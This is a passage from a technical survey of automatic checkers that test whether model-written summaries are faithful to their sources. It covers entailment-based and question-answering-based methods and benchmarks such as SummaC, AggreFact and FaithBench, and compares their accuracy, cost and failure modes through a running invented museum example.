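The classifier that did best with those marked words judges units smaller than a sentence. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020) introduced this classifier as dependency-arc entailment. A program called a dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it belongs with and labels the link, for example as a subject or an object. In "The museum opened in 1913", one link joins "museum" to "opened" and another joins "1913" to "opened". The Velden source, which gives 1931,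 supports the first link but not the second. The model scores each link separately, so a user can see which part of the sentence is wrong.

No dataset of labelled links existed, so Goyal and Durrett made one with a paraphrasing model that generates ten versions of a sentence and ranks them. They labelled links in a trusted paraphrase as supported, and links that appeared only in the lowest-ranked versions as unsupported, assuming that those versions contained the most mistakes. These rough labels matched Goyal and Durrett's own judgements 82% of the time on a sample of 100 sentence pairs.

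On Falke and colleagues' 373 pairs, the link-based model preferred the correct sentence 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for human readers. Much of that improvement had nothing to do with links, since an ordinary sentence-level entailment model built on the same pretrained network, ELECTRA, scored 82.0%, about six pairs fewer. There is better evidence for small units from a comparison that trained both kinds of model on 42,000 examples from the same entailment dataset. The link-based model scored 78.5% and the sentence-level one 68.8%.

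Checking small units also has drawbacks. In "The museum has not opened", the link between "museum" and "opened" is the same as in the source, so the model has to detect the "not" from the surrounding words. The model also tends to reject harmless synonyms. Combining the link scores is difficult too, because in principle one unsupported link makes the whole sentence unfaithful. Goyal and Durrett found that taking the lowest score was unstable, so they averaged the scores, which means that many supported links can outweigh an unsupported one.

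### SummaC: scoring every pair of sentences

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) returned to ordinary entailment models and argued that earlier researchers had given them the wrong amount of text. In one of their examples, the model received a whole four-sentence document and a whole three-sentence summary and returned a 0.91 probability of entailment, even though the document did not support the last summary sentence. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence, the highest entailment score for that summary sentence against any document sentence was 0.04.

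Their basic method has four steps:

1. Split the source and the summary into sentences.
2. Run the entailment model on every pair of a source sentence and a summary sentence, and record the probability of entailment.
3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest probability.
4. Average these highest probabilities to get the score for the summary.

Suppose a model summarises the Velden source as "The Velden Museum opened in the 1930s. It stands beside a lake." The entailment model might return these probabilities:

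| Source sentence | "The Velden Museum opened in the 1930s." | "It stands beside a lake." |
|---|---|---|
| The Velden Museum opened in 1931. | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Its founder was a botanist. | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Best score | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The summary's score is the average, (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary would pass despite the invented lake. In a ten-sentence summary with nine sentences at 0.95 and the lake sentence at 0.10, the score would be 0.865. A developer could use the lowest sentence score instead of the average, but then a single mistakenly low score from the entailment model would make an accurate summary fail. The separate sentence scores are more useful than the average to a user who wants to find the error.

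Falke and colleagues had used this formula two years earlier with little success. The main difference was the entailment model. When Laban and colleagues ran the formula with an older model like those Falke and colleagues had tried, its balanced accuracy over six datasets was 56.9%. With a newer model and better training data, it was 72.1%.

Splitting the text into sentences mattered less than the paper implies. For a model trained on MultiNLI, a standard entailment dataset, splitting both texts raised accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3%. When the training data also included VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, the model scored 72.1% on both whole texts and single sentences. Splitting seems to have compensated for the first model's difficulty with long input.

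The learned variant, SummaC-Conv, replaces step 3. Taking the highest score relies on a single number, and an entailment model sometimes gives a high score to an unrelated sentence. SummaC-Conv instead uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It sorts them into 50 equal bins between 0 and 1 and counts the scores in each. With only five bins, the scores 0.95 and 0.02 for the sentence about the 1930s would become (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), and the scores for the lake would become (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The method multiplies each count by a learned weight and combines the results into one score for the sentence, then averages the sentence scores over the summary as before.

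The variant needed only 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples for training because it has so few weights to learn. It raised accuracy to 74.4%, but a user can no longer trace a low score to a particular source sentence. Both variants process a little over 430 news articles a minute on one graphics card, far more than checkers that generate and answer questions about the text.

### AlignScore and HHEM: training on many kinds of task

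Better training data had helped SummaC, and AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) uses much more of it. The model has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, fact-checking and paraphrase, all converted into pairs of a context and a claim. As described in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the summary into sentences, scores every pair, keeps the highest score for each sentence, and averages those scores. SummaC uses the same formula, but AlignScore's chunks are long enough to hold several sentences and the references between them.

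AlignScore's large training set contained mislabeled examples. To turn question-answering data into false claims, the developers had a language model invent wrong answers, but some of the invented answers were right. Wang and colleagues removed many of these and trained a different base model on about a tenth as much data, with better results. They also found that AlignScore could mishandle small changes in how a name or number was written. The Blue Ridge Mountains reach about 2,000 feet according to one source, and AlignScore scored a claim with "2,000 ft" at 0.98 but the same claim with "2000 ft" at 0.02. When they misspelled the name of Napoleon's wife, Marie Louise, as "Mari Louze", the score stayed at 0.97. Their own version, which they trained partly on altered names and numbers, scored the claim without the comma at 0.86 and the one with the misspelled name at 0.44.

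Vectara's HHEM, the classifier behind the company's hallucination leaderboard, is the same kind of model. The first version, released in November 2023, takes the source and the summary as one pair, without splitting either text. Vectara says it started with DeBERTa, a pretrained network related to BERT, and trained the network first on entailment data and then on datasets labeled for factual consistency, including VitaminC.

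One of Vectara's own examples shows how much can depend on the 0.5 threshold. For the source "A man walks into a bar and buys a drink" and the claim "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub", the first HHEM returned 0.61, so the claim passes. A strict reader would reject it, because the source doesn't mention alcohol or say that the man drank anything.

The first HHEM could take only 512 tokens of source and summary combined, so it could not have scored the leaderboard's current articles, some of which run to 32,000 tokens. Vectara now uses a commercial version, HHEM-2.3, for the leaderboard and offers a smaller one, HHEM-2.1-Open, as a free download. The open version has about 110 million parameters, according to Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*. It accepts long documents, but its base model was trained mostly on short passages, and Vectara reports that the commercial version detects hallucinations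 better. The open version's verdicts on long articles may therefore differ from the leaderboard's.

### MiniCheck: training examples that need several sentences

None of this training data dealt directly with sentences that contain several facts, each supported by a different part of the source. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a summary of an interview said that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview had said, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines". The expert disagreed only about labour, so a quarter of the summary's content is wrong. To catch this error, a checker has to separate the facts in the claim and combine remarks from two speakers.

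Tang and colleagues, who built MiniCheck, used GPT-4 to write training examples with this structure. One of their procedures starts from a claim and builds documents around it. An invented claim, "A botanist founded the Velden Museum, which opened in 1931", shows the steps:

1. A language model splits the claim into single facts, such as "A botanist founded the Velden Museum."
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Ada Brandt founded the Velden Museum" and "Brandt was a botanist."
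3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, say the one about Brandt's profession. If the remaining sentences don't supply the missing fact in some other way, this document does not support the claim.

The two documents are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a model can't learn to separate them by counting shared words. Relying on shared words had caused the models in Falke and colleagues' experiments to fail.

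The other procedure starts from real documents, because documents invented by GPT-4 might differ from the texts users want to check. It cuts a document into three parts and has GPT-4 summarise each part in one sentence. It then deletes the source sentences one at a time and relabels the facts in the summary after each deletion. It also pairs each summary with the other two parts of the document, which may indirectly support some of the summary.

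The two procedures gave 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI and trained a 770-million-parameter model on all 35,000, less than a hundredth of the number AlignScore had used. The model was nearly as accurate as GPT-4, and checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24 in computing time, compared with $107 for GPT-4. MiniCheck returns only "supported" or "unsupported", so it does not separate claims that the source contradicts from claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

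Many checking systems first split a sentence into separate facts and check each one. Tang and colleagues found that this step changed GPT-4's balanced accuracy by only 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4, while multiplying the cost by two to four. The step was apparently unnecessary for MiniCheck because it was trained on claims containing several facts. Splitting can still show a user which fact is unsupported.

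### FaithLens: a verdict with an explanation

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, to explain its verdicts. They started with the kinds of examples MiniCheck used and other public data, and had a DeepSeek reasoning model write an explanation and a verdict for each example. They then discarded examples if the verdict was wrong, the explanation did not make the correct label more likely, or the example did little to help with other kinds of cases. This left 28,000 of the 52,000 examples. Training without the filters gave clearly worse results, despite the additional data.

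A second stage of training used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a reward strengthens the better ones. FaithLens received one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if a weaker model also reached the correct verdict after reading the explanation. This is a clever way to score explanations without human readers, but it rewards any explanation that leads to the right answer, even if the reasons it gives are poor. An explanation that only stated the verdict might pass. The main test of explanation quality, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, covered only cases where the verdict was correct, so it shows little about the quality of the explanations when FaithLens is wrong.

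Si and colleagues report that 1,200 checks cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, and that FaithLens had a slightly higher average score. The next table converts the published costs to 1,000 checks. The figures for FaithLens and GPT-5.2 come from a different set of texts than the other figures, so only large differences are informative.

| Checker | Training examples | Parameters | Cost of 1,000 checks |
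|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency-arc entailment | 95,000 | 110 million | $0.02 |
| SummaC-Conv | 381,000 | 60 million | $0.07 |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | 355 million | $0.02 |
| MiniCheck | 35,000 | 770 million | $0.02 |
| FaithLens | 28,000 | 8 billion | $0.08 |
| GPT-4, prompted as a judge | none for this task | not published | $8.23 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge | none for this task | not published | $12.75 |

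FaithLens costs several times as much to run as MiniCheck, partly because it is larger and partly because it writes out its reasoning and explanation before the verdict. But it is still about 150 times cheaper than GPT-5.2, and MiniCheck is more than 400 times cheaper than GPT-4. These savings matter to a company that wants to check every answer its chatbot gives.

### What these checkers still get wrong

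Any method that compares single sentences fails when a fact is spread over several. The two sentences of the Velden source together support "A botanist founded the museum that opened in 1931", but neither does alone, so SummaC would give the claim a low score. Laban and colleagues tried blocks of two source sentences, which raised accuracy by only 0.3 points and can't help when the relevant sentences are far apart. MiniCheck's training targets this problem more directly, but Tang and colleagues note that their test sets don't require a checker to combine evidence from widely separated passages or from different documents.

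Long sources are hard to check whether or not the checker splits them. Laban and colleagues found that entailment models failed on whole documents of 50 or more sentences. Splitting the document solves that problem but creates more chances for a false match. Suppose each unrelated source sentence has a 1% chance of wrongly getting a high score. With 33 source sentences, the average in FactCC's test set, there is a 28% chance that at least one will appear to support an invented claim. With 100 sentences, the chance is 63%. Larger chunks reduce the number of comparisons, but a fact whose evidence is split between two chunks may look unsupported.

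Pronouns cause a related difficulty. A checker that reads the source one sentence at a time has to infer that "its" in "Its founder was a botanist" refers to the museum. Pronouns in the summary, as in "It stands beside a lake", cause the same problem. A language model can replace the pronouns before the check. Tang and colleagues tried this on seven datasets, and the rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims. It did not change GPT-4's average accuracy and slightly lowered MiniCheck's. The checkers may already infer the right referent when the source and the claim are plainly about the same thing. That would not help with a summary that uses "he" for the wrong one of two men, because the sentence might be true of the man the checker assumes.

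Arithmetic is harder still for a model that matches a claim to a passage. If a source gives 400 visitors on Saturday and 350 on Sunday, it supports "750 people came over the weekend", although the number 750 does not appear there. FactCC's number swaps train a classifier to treat a figure that differs from the one in the source as a sign of error, but here the different figure is correct. AlignScore's trouble with "2000" involved only the number's format, but a model that a missing comma can mislead is unlikely to add reliably. A checker that writes out its reasoning, as FaithLens does, can at least work through the addition.

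A checker is working as intended when it flags a true addition, such as the correct "2016" in the London election summary. A developer who wants to keep such additions can look up documents about the flagged claim and run the checker again with those as the source, which MiniCheck's design allows. The claim passes if the new documents support it, so the result depends on how reliable they are.

Even without a second source, the boundary between an addition and a fair inference is unclear. Readers who accept "A scientist founded the museum" may still reject "The founder had a university degree", though it is probably true. Goyal and Durrett point out that there is no standard rule for how much background knowledge a checker should allow, and that the amount depends on the people who label each dataset. A trained checker learns the rule those people followed, which may not be the one its user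 wants.

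## How can questions and answers check a text against its source?

If a summary is faithful, a question about something it states should get the same answer from the summary and from the source. A checker can therefore generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. Different answers suggest a hallucination, which, as in the last section, means content that the source does not support. The best early checker of this kind agreed with human labels more often than SummaC, which compares sentences by entailment. But these checkers are slow and surprisingly bad at showing which words of a summary are wrong.

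### QAGS and FEQA

Two such checkers appeared in 2020. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, and Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, introduced the other. They share four steps:

1. Choose answer phrases. The checker picks out names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. Generate questions. A model receives the summary text and one phrase, and writes a question that the phrase answers.
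3. Answer the questions. A reading-comprehension model looks for each answer in the source. QAGS also answers each question from the summary, while FEQA simply uses the phrase from step 1.
4. Compare the answers. The score for each question is the share of words that the two answers have in common (F1, as in ROUGE), and the summary's score is the average.

QAGS generates up to 100 questions for each summary. It drops duplicates, very short questions and any that its own model cannot answer from the summary, then keeps the 20 most probable.

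Suppose a model summarises the Velden source as "A botanist founded the Velden Museum, which opened in 1913. It stands beside a lake." The checker might produce this:

| Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded the Velden Museum? | a botanist | a botanist | 1 |
| When did the Velden Museum open? | 1913 | 1931 | 0 |
| What does the museum stand beside? | a lake | no answer | 0 |

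The summary scores 1/3. The contradicted year and the unsupported lake both get 0, but a reader can tell them apart from the answers, whereas MiniCheck would label both "unsupported". This requires a reading-comprehension model that can report that a question has no answer. One version of FEQA used a model that always had to pick a phrase, so it might have answered "a botanist" to the question about the lake.

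Comparing words is crude. If the two answers were "in 1913" and "in 1931", they would share one of their two words and score 0.5. If the summary called the founder a scientist, "scientist" and "botanist" would score 0, even though the source supports the claim.

Even so, QAGS correlated much better with human ratings than word-overlap scores did on CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Its correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.30 for the best of the other scores. On XSum its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.13 for ROUGE-1, even on an easier version of the task. Wang and colleagues had put the journalist's introductory sentence back into each article because human raters struggled to identify errors without it.

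Durmus and colleagues rated single sentences instead of whole summaries, so their correlations of 0.32 and 0.26 on the same two kinds of news can't be compared with those for QAGS. The ESIM entailment model had almost no correlation with the ratings of their sentences, but entailment models soon improved. On Falke and colleagues' sentence pairs, QAGS scored the correct sentence higher 72.1% of the time, ahead of FactCC at 70.0% but well behind dependency-arc entailment, which appeared the same year.

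### Comparing answers by meaning

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) replaced the word comparison with an entailment model. The checker puts the question in front of each answer, then tests whether the source's version entails the checked text's version. "Who founded the Velden Museum? A botanist" entails "Who founded the Velden Museum? A scientist", so "a scientist" now scores 1. A contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. If the model finds neither entailment nor contradiction, the checker counts shared words instead.

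Q² was designed for chatbots that base their replies on a given text. On 600 replies, half of them consistent with the text, it classified 77.3% correctly. Accuracy was 73.1% without the entailment step and 65.3% when the entailment model alone was applied to the whole reply. Small talk caused some of the errors. One chatbot replied "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", and Q² generated the question "What is purple?". The answer in the reply was "my favorite color", which the source text did not give.

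### Asking questions from the source as well

A faithful summary can still leave out everything important. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions drawn from the source and checked whether the summary contained the answers. Another model weights each of these questions by how likely a human-written summary is to contain its answer.

Suppose a summary reads "The Velden Museum opened in 1931," and the source gives matching answers to every question generated from it. The first part of the summary's score is then 1. For the second part, suppose the source yields one question about the opening, with weight 0.8, and one about the founder, with weight 0.4. The summary answers only the first, so it scores 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. QuestEval combines the two parts as F1 combines precision and recall, which gives 0.8, so the summary loses a fifth of its score for being incomplete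 even though it is faithful to the source.

That is reasonable for a measure of overall quality, but it makes QuestEval worse at checking a summary against its source. On SummEval, a set of expert-rated summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, QuestEval's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the consistency ratings. Using only the questions from the summary raised the correlation to 0.46.

### Which component matters most?

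Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, built a checker from the best available parts and then replaced one part at a time. The complete checker had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on their validation data. The table gives its accuracy when each part alone was replaced by the worst alternative they tried.

| Part | Best choice | Worst alternative | Accuracy with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
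| Answer phrases | all noun phrases | names only | 66.4% |
| Question generator | BART, which writes long questions close to the summary's wording | a smaller T5 model | 67.0% |
| Unanswerable questions | drop those the summary can't answer, and score 0 for those the source can't | do neither | 67.4% |
| Answer comparison | a model trained on human judgements of answers | exact match | 68.4% |
| Question answering | a large ELECTRA model | UnifiedQA | 75.7% |

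Asking only about names caused the largest loss, because the average summary had just three of them. Among more sensible choices, the question generator and the handling of unanswerable questions mattered most. Suppose a summary includes the false claim that a botanist designed the Velden Museum, and the source doesn't name a designer. A model forced to guess may well answer "a botanist", and the claim would then pass the check.

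The choice of question-answering model had surprisingly little effect, given that most of QAGS's errors came from the question-answering step. But Fabbri and colleagues used the same ELECTRA model throughout to determine whether a question was answerable, so their test shows only that the choice of model matters little once that has been determined.

The next table shows each checker's correlation with human ratings of consistency. The XSum figures for ROUGE-1 and QAGS come from Wang and colleagues. Scialom and colleagues reported the other figures in the first three rows, using their own implementation of QAGS on SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues measured the figures in the last two rows.

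| Checker | SummEval | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, one reference summary | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| QAGS | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| QuestEval | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| SummaC, basic method | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| QAFactEval | 0.61 | 0.44 |

Fabbri and colleagues got lower figures for QuestEval, 0.41 and 0.23, so small differences between rows mean little. QAFactEval leads on SummEval by too much to dismiss for this reason, but it only matched SummaC on XSum.

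### Accumulating errors and slow checks

A checker with several steps can go wrong at each of them. Wang and colleagues read 400 questions that QAGS had generated about XSum summaries, along with the answers. Nearly 9% of the questions were nonsensical, and the model answered 32.5% wrongly from the article, compared with under 2% from the summary. In another 8% of cases, both answers were right but worded too differently to match. For example, one question was about where some mummified birds had been found. The answer from the summary was "ancient Egypt" and the answer from the article was "six separate catacombs", so QAGS scored the pair as a mismatch.

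Averaging over many questions reduces the effect of such mistakes. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, the correlation for QAGS rose from 0.42 with five questions to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. But averaging doesn't help when most of the mistakes shift the score in the same direction. Durmus and colleagues found that their question-answering model made more mistakes on long articles, which would tend to lower the scores of even faithful summaries.

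Every extra question also takes time. *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) calls the approach complicated and inefficient because each step needs its own model. Scialom and colleagues reduced this work by generating questions with a search that keeps one candidate at a time instead of 20, which lowered QuestEval's average correlation across four qualities only from 0.356 to 0.344. The checker still has to generate and answer the questions, whereas an entailment model judges consistency directly.

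### Can the answers show which words are wrong?

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, tested whether QuestEval and QAFactEval can locate errors in real summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong. On all three test sets, both metrics did worse than a trivial method that flags any content word missing from the source. The table for the Velden summary, by contrast, seems to locate both errors exactly.

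The checker flags correct details mainly because its questions copy errors from the summary. Suppose the summary is "The Velden Museum opened in 1931 beside a lake," but the source mentions no lake. To check the year, the checker may ask "When did the Velden Museum open beside a lake?" A careful model finds no lake in the source and reports no answer, so the checker flags 1931 even though the year is correct. Tests on whole summaries had not exposed this problem because the summary as a whole still rightly gets a low score.

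Questions often copy errors from the summary they are meant to check. In one set of unfaithful XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained material that the article did not support, compared with 45% of QuestEval's. QAFactEval's long questions improved its overall accuracy, but they also create more opportunities to copy an error.

Shorter questions have a different problem, which is that they can have more than one correct answer. One summary correctly mentioned heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, but the article also reported rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. A model asked "Where was there heavy rain?" can therefore give a correct answer that doesn't match the summary.

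Kamoi and colleagues then had people write 2,186 short, medium and long questions for 150 summaries. Questions of all three lengths did about as well as automatically generated ones. Results improved only when the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best question for each phrase, which no real checker can do. About a quarter of the wrong words were outside the names and noun phrases that these checkers ask about, so the checkers can detect a wrong verb, for example, only indirectly.

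Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment to question answering. They argue that a question long enough to be clear contains nearly the whole sentence, so answering it is already a weak form of entailment. Their argument is convincing for locating errors, but for scoring whole summaries the two methods seem to detect partly different things. On the six datasets of the SummaC benchmark, QAFactEval had an average balanced accuracy of 77.8%, SummaC's learned variant 74.3%, and a combination of the two 79.5%. The combination was trained on a small number of human labels for each dataset, but training either method alone on those labels brought no improvement, so the gain came from combining them. With artificial training data instead of human labels, the combination reached 78.3%, barely better than QAFactEval alone.

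### One language model for every step

A prompted language model can now choose the phrases, write the questions, answer them and compare the answers, so developers no longer need a separate model for each step. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for every step except the comparison, on documents of up to 27,000 words. It prompts a model to write four to ten questions about a summary, in order of importance, and to answer them from the document or return "UNANSWERABLE". It then compares the answers using a simpler similarity measure, such as the share of words they have in common.

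They prompt for "how" and "why" questions as well as questions about names and dates. These could catch errors that the earlier checkers were unlikely to find. For example, if a summary says that the Velden Museum's founder became a botanist because the museum opened in 1931, the question "Why did the founder become a botanist?" has no answer in the source.

The summarising model also uses the mismatched answers to revise its summary. It receives the question, its own answer and the document's answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that consistency scores rose by up to 47% for summaries that had started out poor. The checker's agreement with human ratings of consistency reached a Kendall correlation of 0.68, where 1 means that both put the summaries in the same order. Both figures are best cases, and Kendall correlations can't be compared with the Pearson correlations in the table above. A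 better model doesn't solve the problem of copied errors either, because the questions still come from the summary. If a question mentions the invented lake, a model that follows the prompt strictly should still return "UNANSWERABLE".

In *Trust but Verify*, a survey of faithfulness checks, Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer (2025) call question-based checkers the most effective tools available, despite the computation they require and their dependence on good components. That seems generous, since the same survey reports that the TRUE comparison found entailment and question-based methods strongest, without ranking one above the other. The older checkers remain in use. *QFS-Composer* (2026), a summarisation system for low-resource languages, includes QAGS and QuestEval in its account of evaluation.

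Much of the newer work skips the questions and checks claims directly. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes this as increasingly common since the arrival of large language models. Another alternative is to ask the same questions about every summary. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), a language-model judge reads the source and the summary, then scores the summary from 0 to 10 on each of a fixed list of questions about faithfulness. Because these questions don't come from the summary, they can't repeat its errors, but they also don't produce a pair of answers, such as 1913 and 1931, that a reader can check.

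## How closely do source checkers agree with human readers?

The best checkers now score about 80% balanced accuracy against human labels on summaries written by systems from around 2020. On a set of language-model summaries chosen because checkers disagreed about them, the best ordinary checker scored 69%. Checkers and human readers disagree partly because readers overlook errors and differ on what counts as one. In this section, hallucination again means content that the source does not support.

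### The SummaC benchmark and TRUE

Early developers mostly tested checkers on their own data with their own measures, so their scores were hard to compare. Laban and colleagues built SummaC and also assembled a shared test from six sets of news summaries with human labels, reducing every label to consistent or inconsistent. The share of consistent summaries ranged from 7% in one set to 91% in another, so they scored checkers by balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50% regardless of that share.

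| Checker | Average over six sets | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 74.4% | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| SummaC, basic method | 72.1% | 83.8% | 58.4% |
| QuestEval | 69.4% | 82.1% | 62.1% |
| Dependency-arc entailment | 64.2% | 75.9% | 50.8% |
| FactCC | 62.8% | 75.9% | 57.6% |
| FEQA | 58.7% | 69.9% | 53.6% |

QAFactEval later raised the highest average to 77.8%. Accuracy differs more between a checker's best and worst datasets than between most checkers. FactCC and SummaC-Conv both did best on the summaries labelled by FactCC's developers, and SummaC-Conv's training examples and tuning data also came from the FactCC project. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset. A user with a new kind of document has no such examples, so accuracy in use may well be lower.

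*TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) used AUROC to compare 12 scoring methods on 11 datasets, which cover chatbot replies, fact-checking claims and paraphrases as well as news summaries. Entailment models and question-based checkers did best, and combining the two did better still. Every method did poorly on long inputs and on the personal remarks that chatbots make.

The labels in *TRUE* share a scale but follow different rules. A summary from the SummEval dataset counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it the top mark for consistency. For summaries from the QAGS study, two out of three readers decide the label for each sentence. A single doubtful reader is therefore enough to fail a summary from SummEval, but not one from QAGS.

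### Do checkers keep up with newer summarisers?

Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, introduced AggreFact, which groups labelled summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. They found that much of the recent progress in checking was on summaries from older systems, whose errors mattered less by then. They also tried to standardize the names of error types. Earlier papers had used 16, including both "number error" and "quantity error".

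AggreFact's newest group is now dated too, because its summaries come from BART, T5 and PEGASUS, pretrained models fine-tuned to summarise that predate ChatGPT. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran the same checkers on this group and on three sets of summaries by large language models. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy when it judged the whole summary at once. The two language-model judges at the bottom used the same prompt.

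| Checker | AggreFact, newest group | RAGTruth | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74.2% | 66.3% | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

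The small trained checkers are within ten points of the best judge on the older summaries but fall far behind on the newer ones. HHEM's score drops on RAGTruth even though its training data included other examples from that dataset. Splitting the summaries into claims helped some of the small checkers, raising AlignScore's result on RAGTruth from 52.8% to 67.9%, but it lowered GPT-4o's score there. The judges' scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.8% on FaithBench with one prompt and 66.6% with another.

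These sets differ in subject as well as age, since TofuEval's summaries are of meetings. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, offer a closer comparison because one of their datasets, UniSumEval, has summaries by three generations of systems. They measured how well each checker's scores for long documents correlated with the share of sentences people marked as consistent.

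| Checker | Summarisers before large language models | Open language models | Proprietary language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.14 |

On summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, only Gemini had a correlation with human scores distinguishable from zero. The other checkers' weak results may partly reflect too little variation in the human scores. If nearly all summaries by the strongest models are nearly free of errors, their human scores hardly differ, and a few doubtful labels can outweigh the differences that remain.

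Checkers now have to deal with more than summaries. In 2024 the developers of MiniCheck extended AggreFact into LLM-AggreFact, the test on which MiniCheck came close to GPT-4, which includes answers that language models based on retrieved documents. According to Zhong and Litman, Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger relative of MiniCheck, led on this test by mid-2025, but it did not lead on all long documents. On one of their collections, its AUROC for separating faithful summaries from unfaithful ones was 0.62, while the older and much smaller AlignScore reached 0.85. On another, its scores had a correlation of 0.94 with human scores, the highest of the 11 checkers.

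### FaithBench: the summaries that divide checkers

*FaithBench* consists of 660 summaries of 66 short passages, with each passage summarized by ten different language models. Bao and colleagues, many of them at Vectara, took the passages from the company's original leaderboard. To avoid using their annotators' time on errors that software already finds, they ran five checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, and kept only passages for which the checkers disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They later dropped passages that contradicted themselves, passages that contained stray captions or advertisements, and sports reports full of terms that the annotators did not know.

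Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the doubtful words in each summary and gave each marked span one of three labels. The examples here are invented and refer to the Velden source.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | contradicts the source, or adds something neither supported nor true | The museum opened in 1913. |
| Benign | clearly goes beyond the source, but is true or reasonable and acceptable to a reader | The museum opened in 1931, between the world wars. |
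| Questionable | readers may disagree about whether it is a hallucination | The founder was an expert on plants. |

Each summary gets the worst label given to any part of it. The results change considerably depending on which labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest share of the ten models. When benign and questionable content were also counted, its share rose to 84%, which tied for seventh-lowest.

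To score the checkers, Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. Vectara's commercial HHEM-2.1 reached 55.7% and the best version of MiniCheck 55.0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 44.9%, worse than guessing.

Checkers score low on FaithBench in large part because it selected summaries on which checkers disagreed. When two checkers disagree about a summary, one is right and the other wrong, so their accuracies on such summaries average exactly 50%, however good both are elsewhere. A low score on FaithBench is therefore weak evidence of how often a checker is wrong on ordinary text. Selection probably doesn't explain the low scores entirely, because GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck were not used to choose the summaries and still scored below 58%.

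The ambiguous labels lower the scores further. Tamber and colleagues rescored a 75-passage version of FaithBench, leaving out benign and questionable summaries and using the majority label instead of the most severe one. With a prompt from the same earlier study, GPT-4o scored 62.5%, up from 56.3% in the original test. The highest score in their comparison was 68.8%, for o3-mini with a different prompt.

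### FaithJudge: showing the judge marked examples

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in the same paper, gives a language-model judge annotated examples before it assesses a summary. The examples are other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinated words, labelled them and linked them to the relevant part of the source. In the FaithBench test, the examples were the nine other summaries of each passage.

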